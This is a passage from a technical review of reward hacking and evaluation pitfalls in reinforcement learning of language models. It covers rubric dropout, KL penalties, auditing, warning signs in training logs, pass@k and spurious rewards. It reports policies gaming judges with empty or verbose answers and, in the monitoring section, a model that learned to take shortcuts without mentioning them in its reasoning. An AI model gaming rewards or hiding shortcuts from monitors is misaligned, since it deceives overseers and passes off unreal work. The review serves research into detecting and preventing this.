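where each log-probability is an average per token. The gap is usually negative. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, the answers it would write with it. In all four of the main runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the best score from the three frontier judges. The training reward itself peaked at or near the last checkpoint every time, so it never gave a reason to stop.

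The signal measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric is bad. With the strong judge, the signal kept improving until the end of training, although judges without the rubric preferred the starting model.

### Ensembles, pessimistic scores and changing rubrics

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. Averaging the scores reduces errors that the models make independently, and a pessimistic score also penalises disagreement. Suppose five models all score one answer 2 and score another 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Both answers average 2. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves the first at 2 but lowers the second to 0, so training doesn't reward the policy for exploiting the one model that overrates the second answer.

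Pessimism does not correct a bias that all five models share, such as extra credit for length. It can also lower the score of a good but unusual answer on which the models disagree. Developers must also train and run the extra models, which is one reason Yang and colleagues look for a method that uses fewer resources.

Their method, rubric dropout, removes a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step but always keeps at least three. All answers in a group are graded on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The judge grades the full rubric in a single call, so dropout needs no extra calls. The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores from the stronger judge.

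| Questions | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it, and it barely changed the best scores. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a better policy than continuing with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when a developer can't check the policy often enough to find the peak.

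Dropping criteria independently also usually fails to remove a shortcut that several of them reward. If three criteria all ask for clear organisation in different words, dropping each with a probability of 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues' block dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, which raises this to 50% and further improved scores late in training.

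### The KL penalty

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked much like early stopping. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance and raised the proxy score for a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

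A KL penalty can also be too weak to stop an obvious hack. Suppose the reference policy gives an empty response once in a million answers, and the judge accepts it 70% of the time. A policy that always gives that response has a KL divergence of $\log(1{,}000{,}000) = 13.8$ from the reference policy. At *DeepSeekMath*'s penalty weight of 0.04, the penalty is 0.55, which leaves a net reward of 0.15. This is more than the reference policy receives if it solves fewer than 15% of the problems. At *DeepSeek-R1*'s weight of 0.001, the penalty is only 0.014. A weight of 0.1 would make the hack's net reward negative, but it would also hold back real improvements that need a large change in the policy.

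KL is useful to record even if the training objective doesn't include it. A sudden rise shows that the policy has moved to answers it rarely gave before, and the verifier has been tested least on those answers.

### Auditing the answers that score highest

People can recognise an empty answer at once, so even a small audit can catch the crudest hacks. An audit needs fewer answers if it samples where hacks are concentrated. If 1% of all answers are hacks, a random sample needs about 300 answers for a 95% chance of including one, but if all the hacks are among the top-scoring tenth, 30 answers from that tenth are enough.

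With a pass-or-fail reward, every passing answer has the same score, so an auditor cannot pick out the top tenth. The auditor can instead read the passing answers to prompts that the policy failed until recently. These answers show what the policy learned from the latest training, as the newly credited criteria did in the rubric study.

Labels from an audit can also be used to correct training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which correctness labels for some of the answers can reduce hacking while improving correctness, and designs a correction to the training update that meets these conditions. Labelling is expensive when the errors are subtle, because it takes an expert to judge a long proof or a medical answer, and new labels are needed as the policy changes.

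### Reading the model's reasoning

Models that reason before answering often state in their reasoning that they are about to take a shortcut. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI study, GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model during a training run on coding tasks. It caught much more reward hacking than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs.

Penalising the policy whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut may teach it to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes evidence of this from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed an existing training run that had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

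Signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common during the run. If hacking itself increased by that much, hacks that the reasoning didn't mention became about four times as frequent. In a similar run where the reward could no longer depend on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. But the incentive is general, because a policy penalised for mentioning shortcuts can avoid the penalty by taking fewer of them or by mentioning them less, and mentioning them less does not reduce its reward.

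A developer can still use the model's reasoning to find a loophole, then repair the verifier that rewards it. The developer has to run a monitor over long texts, and some hacks will go unmentioned in them. About one in nine went unmentioned even at the start of Google's run.

### Warning signs in training logs

Each sign below can indicate reward hacking but also has an innocent explanation. Reading a sample of the answers is usually the quickest way to tell which applies.

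| What the logs show | Where it has appeared | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The training reward jumps within a short period | Huang and colleagues' run, at about iteration 450 | The policy has learned the answer format, or the length limit has changed |
| The training reward climbs while a held-out judge or stricter check stalls or falls | Yang and colleagues' medical run from step 240; Helff and colleagues' run from about step 250 | The held-out tasks differ from the training tasks, or the judge dislikes a harmless change of style |
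| Answers shrink to a few words and the KL surges | Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, with answers under 30 tokens | A length penalty is too strong, or a bug cuts answers short |
| Answers grow longer and contain more false claims as the rubric score rises | *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | The prompts have become harder and need longer answers; this would not explain a higher share of false claims |
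| Answers to different prompts become alike and the policy's entropy falls | Yang and colleagues' runs without dropout | The policy has settled on a format that suits the task |
| The pass rate rises sharply on the hardest tasks | Helff and colleagues' tests, where over 90% of shortcuts were in the harder half | Real progress has reached those tasks |
| Stronger judges reject a growing share of newly credited criteria | *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from 39% to 65% | Real gains have run out, so mistakes make up more of what remains |
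| The reasoning mentions shortcuts less often, but the solutions show as many signs of them | Google's run with pressure on the written reasoning | The policy describes the same steps in different words |

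## Telling real gains from apparent ones

Training a policy against a judge tends to increase the judge's error on the policy's answers, because answers the judge overrates earn extra reward. A constant error would cancel out when scores from before and after training are compared, but an increase in error is counted as improvement. A gain measured by the training judge is therefore usually too large.

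### Grading by a related judge

Whether a method seems to work can depend on the grader. Xia and colleagues' DIPO improved summaries when they were graded by Claude Haiku 5.5, which had also supplied the target labels, but not when they were graded by GPT-6 Luna, which was not used in training.

An unrelated judge removes only the errors it doesn't share with the training judge. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which nine frontier judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. If every pair were equally correlated, the correlation would be about 0.44. The review also describes training against judges that reason before giving a verdict. The resulting answers also fooled a separate gold judge, and reached a win rate of 89.6% in creative writing on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark where an AI judge picks the winners.

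Human raters share fewer of these errors, so Lee and colleagues' comparison of AI and human labels is stronger evidence than a leaderboard score. But human raters have their own biases. In that study, their preference for longer summaries accounted for more than half of each policy's lead over the baseline.

Automatic checks raise a similar problem, because the score can depend on how an answer is written. *Checking the Checkers* reports that four configurations of widely used maths verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same mathematically equivalent rewrites of correct answers. Changing the rule that extracts the final answer can move a MATH score by up to 10 points. If the same matcher produces both the reward and the test score, part of the gain may come from learning to write answers in the form it accepts. Rescoring both models' saved answers with a more lenient matcher is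 an easy way to check this.

### What pass@k measures

Even with a perfect grader, a policy can score higher without solving anything new, because it now reliably gives correct answers that the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) gave only occasionally. Researchers call this sharpening, and they look for it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a problem with success rate $p$,

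$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

and a benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

Suppose a base model is right 5% of the time on every problem, and a trained model is right 90% of the time on half the problems and never on the rest. The trained model has a higher pass@1 (45% against 5%) but a lower pass@64 (50% against 96%). The base model overtakes it at 14 attempts.

The trained model is far better for someone who wants a single answer, but the base model is more useful if a proof checker or test suite can pick out the correct answer from 64 attempts. The base model may also have more room to improve with further training, since it still produces some correct answers to every problem.

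Drawing only $k$ answers per problem gives a noisy estimate of pass@k. Researchers usually draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random subset of $k$ contains at least one of them:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With 3 correct answers out of 256, the estimate of pass@64 is 58%. Putting the observed success rate of 3/256 into the first formula would give 53%, and that shortcut underestimates pass@64 on average.

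### Evidence for sharpening

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on maths, programming and questions about images. Its main maths models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. The trained versions did better at small $k$, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$.

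The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 problems from a competition dataset called Omni-MATH. The table follows that run.

| | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| Step 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| Step 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
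| Step 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

With 821 held-out problems, a drop of one or two points in pass@256 could be chance, but the 5.2-point drop by step 450 is less likely to be. Five other algorithms gave similar results, with held-out pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7%.

On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

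Guessing is also more likely to succeed when $k$ is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniform random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning and saw the same pattern in the remaining 18. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems, where average accuracy was below 5%. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23. The programming results support the same conclusion, and a guess rarely passes a full set of tests.

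Lower diversity explains only part of the loss. When the researchers raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. In contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model's pass@k throughout the tested range, presumably because DeepSeek-R1's answers contained methods that the base model rarely or never used.

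### Can RLVR go further?

One reply is that most experiments stop too early. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which longer, carefully controlled training expanded the set of solvable problems. In Yue and colleagues' run, longer training shrank that set, so extra steps alone are not enough.

Another reply is to count an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. Suppose a base model guesses the right answer to a problem 2% of the time but never reasons soundly. Its pass@256 on that problem is 99%, but it drops to zero if the reasoning must also be sound. Cai and colleagues cite studies that found more favourable results for RLVR with measures of this kind. Such a measure could reverse a comparison on problems with guessable answers, but guessing doesn't easily explain the programming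 results.

The most direct test uses problems that the base model fails to solve. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, generated random arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps and rewarded answers by how close they were to the exact result. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's reward exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the base model. The researchers think it had learned to combine single steps it could already do well. Llama 3.1 8B did not exceed its own best of 16 from before training. Beating 16 attempts is also weaker evidence than beating the 256 used by Yue and colleagues.

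Zhu and Kang also found that coverage increased when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on correct labels, with a higher pass@k than the base model. The version trained on wrong labels was better than the base model only at $k = 1$ and up to 6.1% worse at larger $k$. Label quality may therefore affect coverage even more than it affects the usual score.

Cai and colleagues tried to extend coverage. They sampled 256 answers to each problem, chose 10 problems that the model rarely solved and 10 that it had just failed to solve, and trained it on a stronger teacher model's reasoning for those 20. They then ran ordinary GRPO, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas RLVR without the teacher lowered it by 0.5. The teacher supplied outside information, so this result fits Yue and colleagues' findings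 on imitation and doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone could have found the new solutions.

Outside help can matter because RLVR has nothing to reinforce on a problem the model never solves. *Rate or Fate?* predicts that training also concentrates the model on whichever correct approach was most common at the start. This is harmless on a problem where that approach works, but if the preference carries over to other problems, it could crowd out rarer methods that they need.

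A real language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so in practice "zero" means too rare to sample. If a model solves a problem 1 time in 1,000, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 attempts in a row. If the success rate is 1 in 10,000 and training draws 160 answers, the chance of even one success is 1.6%. Training would reward some of these rare solutions if it drew more samples, or if progress on related problems made them more likely. The theory leaves out the second possibility because it treats each problem separately.

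A model's success rate before training is also a poor guide to what training can achieve. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two pretraining checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 7B, each of which initially solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. With the same correct rewards, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

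As of late 2026, there is fairly good evidence that ordinary RLVR on small open models mostly makes them more reliable at what they can already do. The stronger claim, that the base model sets a fixed limit on what RLVR can achieve, has much weaker support. The trained models in these studies rarely have more than 32 billion parameters, and most runs last a few hundred steps, so the results may not carry over to the much larger runs behind frontier models.

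### Gains from random and wrong rewards

A model can also improve for reasons unrelated to the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and changed only the reward rule. The random rule rewarded each answer with a probability of 50%, whatever it contained. The wrong-answer rule rewarded answers that matched an incorrect label taken from the model's most common answers. The format rule rewarded any answer in a box. The table shows gains in percentage points on MATH-500, where the model started at 49.4%.

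| Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| Wrong answers | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| Random | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Any boxed answer | +13.8 | +10.3 |

The same rewards mostly failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo-2 models, and some of those models got worse. The gains also shrank on AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than the models' training data. On that test, rewards that did not depend on the true answer changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

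The random result is the most surprising, because a random reward has a Youden's J of zero and should give the policy no direction. Even if most of the rewarded answers are correct, that doesn't explain why random rewards help, because GRPO's advantages average to zero and most of the penalised answers are then correct too.

#### Habits the model already had

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score to about 59%, an increase equal to nearly half of the reported gain.

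Shao and colleagues then changed the habit directly by making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised its score by 15.0 points without any training, but the same opening lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 21.6 points. Rewarding the word "python" also helped the Qwen2.5-Math models but did little for others. The same word caused a collapse in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, which is compatible with these results because answers containing it were worse than average in that study, not better.

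Code is only part of the explanation, though. When the researchers rewarded only answers without Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward still gave its full gain on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang found that some of the supposedly wrong labels were correct, which may explain part of that gain but can't explain the gain from random rewards.

#### Clipping

Clipping could make random rewards consistently reinforce what a model already tends to do. Suppose clipping limits a token's probability to within 20% of its old value, so that a token at 50% has limits of 40% and 60%. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally, but once it passes a limit, clipping removes the pushes further out and keeps those that bring it back. The token at 50% can reach both limits. A token at 85% can't reach its upper limit, which would be 102%, so clipping can only push it up. Tokens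 that were already likely therefore gain probability on balance.

In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards raised the score when clipping was on, and runs without clipping did not reproduce the rise. But those runs varied widely between random seeds, and some improved by chance. The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* still attributes the rise to clipping.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything useful, and find that clipping mainly makes the policy more confident, which doesn't reliably raise accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and argue that stronger models benefit more because they give fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. They cite other researchers' experiments in which random rewards brought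 no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

#### Benchmark contamination

Contamination means that test problems were in the model's training data. To test for it, Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases, and it answered 53.6% of all the problems correctly despite the missing text. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen reproduced none of the problems and answered only 2.0% correctly.

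Wu and colleagues then repeated the training on their random arithmetic problems, which could not have been in the training data. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced unstable results with no reliable gain, and reversed rewards made performance collapse. They conclude that spurious rewards had led Qwen to retrieve memorised answers, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism.

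The completion test is strong evidence that Qwen had seen MATH-500. It is weaker evidence that memory caused the gains, because the arithmetic task differs from MATH-500 in ways other than being new. For example, the arithmetic task used a graded reward, and habits such as writing code may help less on it.

Mao and colleagues found gains from random rewards on synthetic problems, so memorised answers can't be the only cause. They trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on identical stored answers with identical random rewards, 16 times each. The earlier checkpoint had just finished general pretraining, while the later one had also begun training on more selective, task-focused data. When the stored answers came from the earlier checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. Since the answers and rewards were the same, the difference must come from the checkpoints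 themselves.

One of the later checkpoint's 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, which accounts for more than nine-tenths of the checkpoint's average gain. With answers from the later checkpoint, the average gain was 13.7 points and the best run reached 57.0%. These results suggest that random updates occasionally uncover an ability the model already has, and that reporting only the best run would greatly exaggerate how often this happens.

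More than one of these explanations could be true. The case for existing habits seems strongest for Qwen2.5-Math, because changing the prompt alone produced much of the gain. In October 2026, *Checking the Checkers* still listed the cause as an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

### What a convincing result needs

Each of the following controls rules out an explanation that has already produced apparent gains:

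- **Several model families.** A method tested only on Qwen may depend on habits that Llama or OLMo lacks.
- **A random-reward baseline.** Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points on MATH-500 with correct rewards, but only 7.7 more than with random ones. A format-only reward is a useful second baseline, because it shows how much comes from learning to present the answer.
- **Benchmarks newer than the training data.** The relevant date is the base model's last training data, so a benchmark that was safe for one generation of models may not be for the next. Asking the model to complete partial problems can expose word-for-word memorisation but may miss problems that it saw in paraphrase.
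- **Several seeds, with intervals.** Training runs vary, as the OLMo-2 experiment shows, and small tests add further noise. One problem on a 30-question AIME is worth 3.3 points. Sampling more answers to the same 30 questions doesn't make up for having so few questions.
- **Equal compute.** In Yue and colleagues' comparison, an algorithm called DAPO beat GRPO by 1.4 points on held-out problems but needed roughly three to six times as many samples per batch as the other algorithms. At test time, a fair comparison might give the base model several attempts and a majority vote if the trained model writes much longer answers.
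- **A tuned prompt for the base model.** *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default one. Wu and colleagues likewise found that the official chat template substantially lowered the base model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only made up for this. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model with better reasoning should at least beat its base model prompted with a few worked examples or asked to reason step by step.
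- **Abilities outside the trained task.** In one experiment that *Checking the Checkers* cites, training on noisy rewards cut Llama 3.2 3B's score on ARC-C, a multiple-choice science test, from 73.9% to 43.9%. Averages can hide losses on the trained task as well. In a study of models that learned from their own answers, pass@1 stayed flat or rose, yet the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7% that they couldn't solve before.
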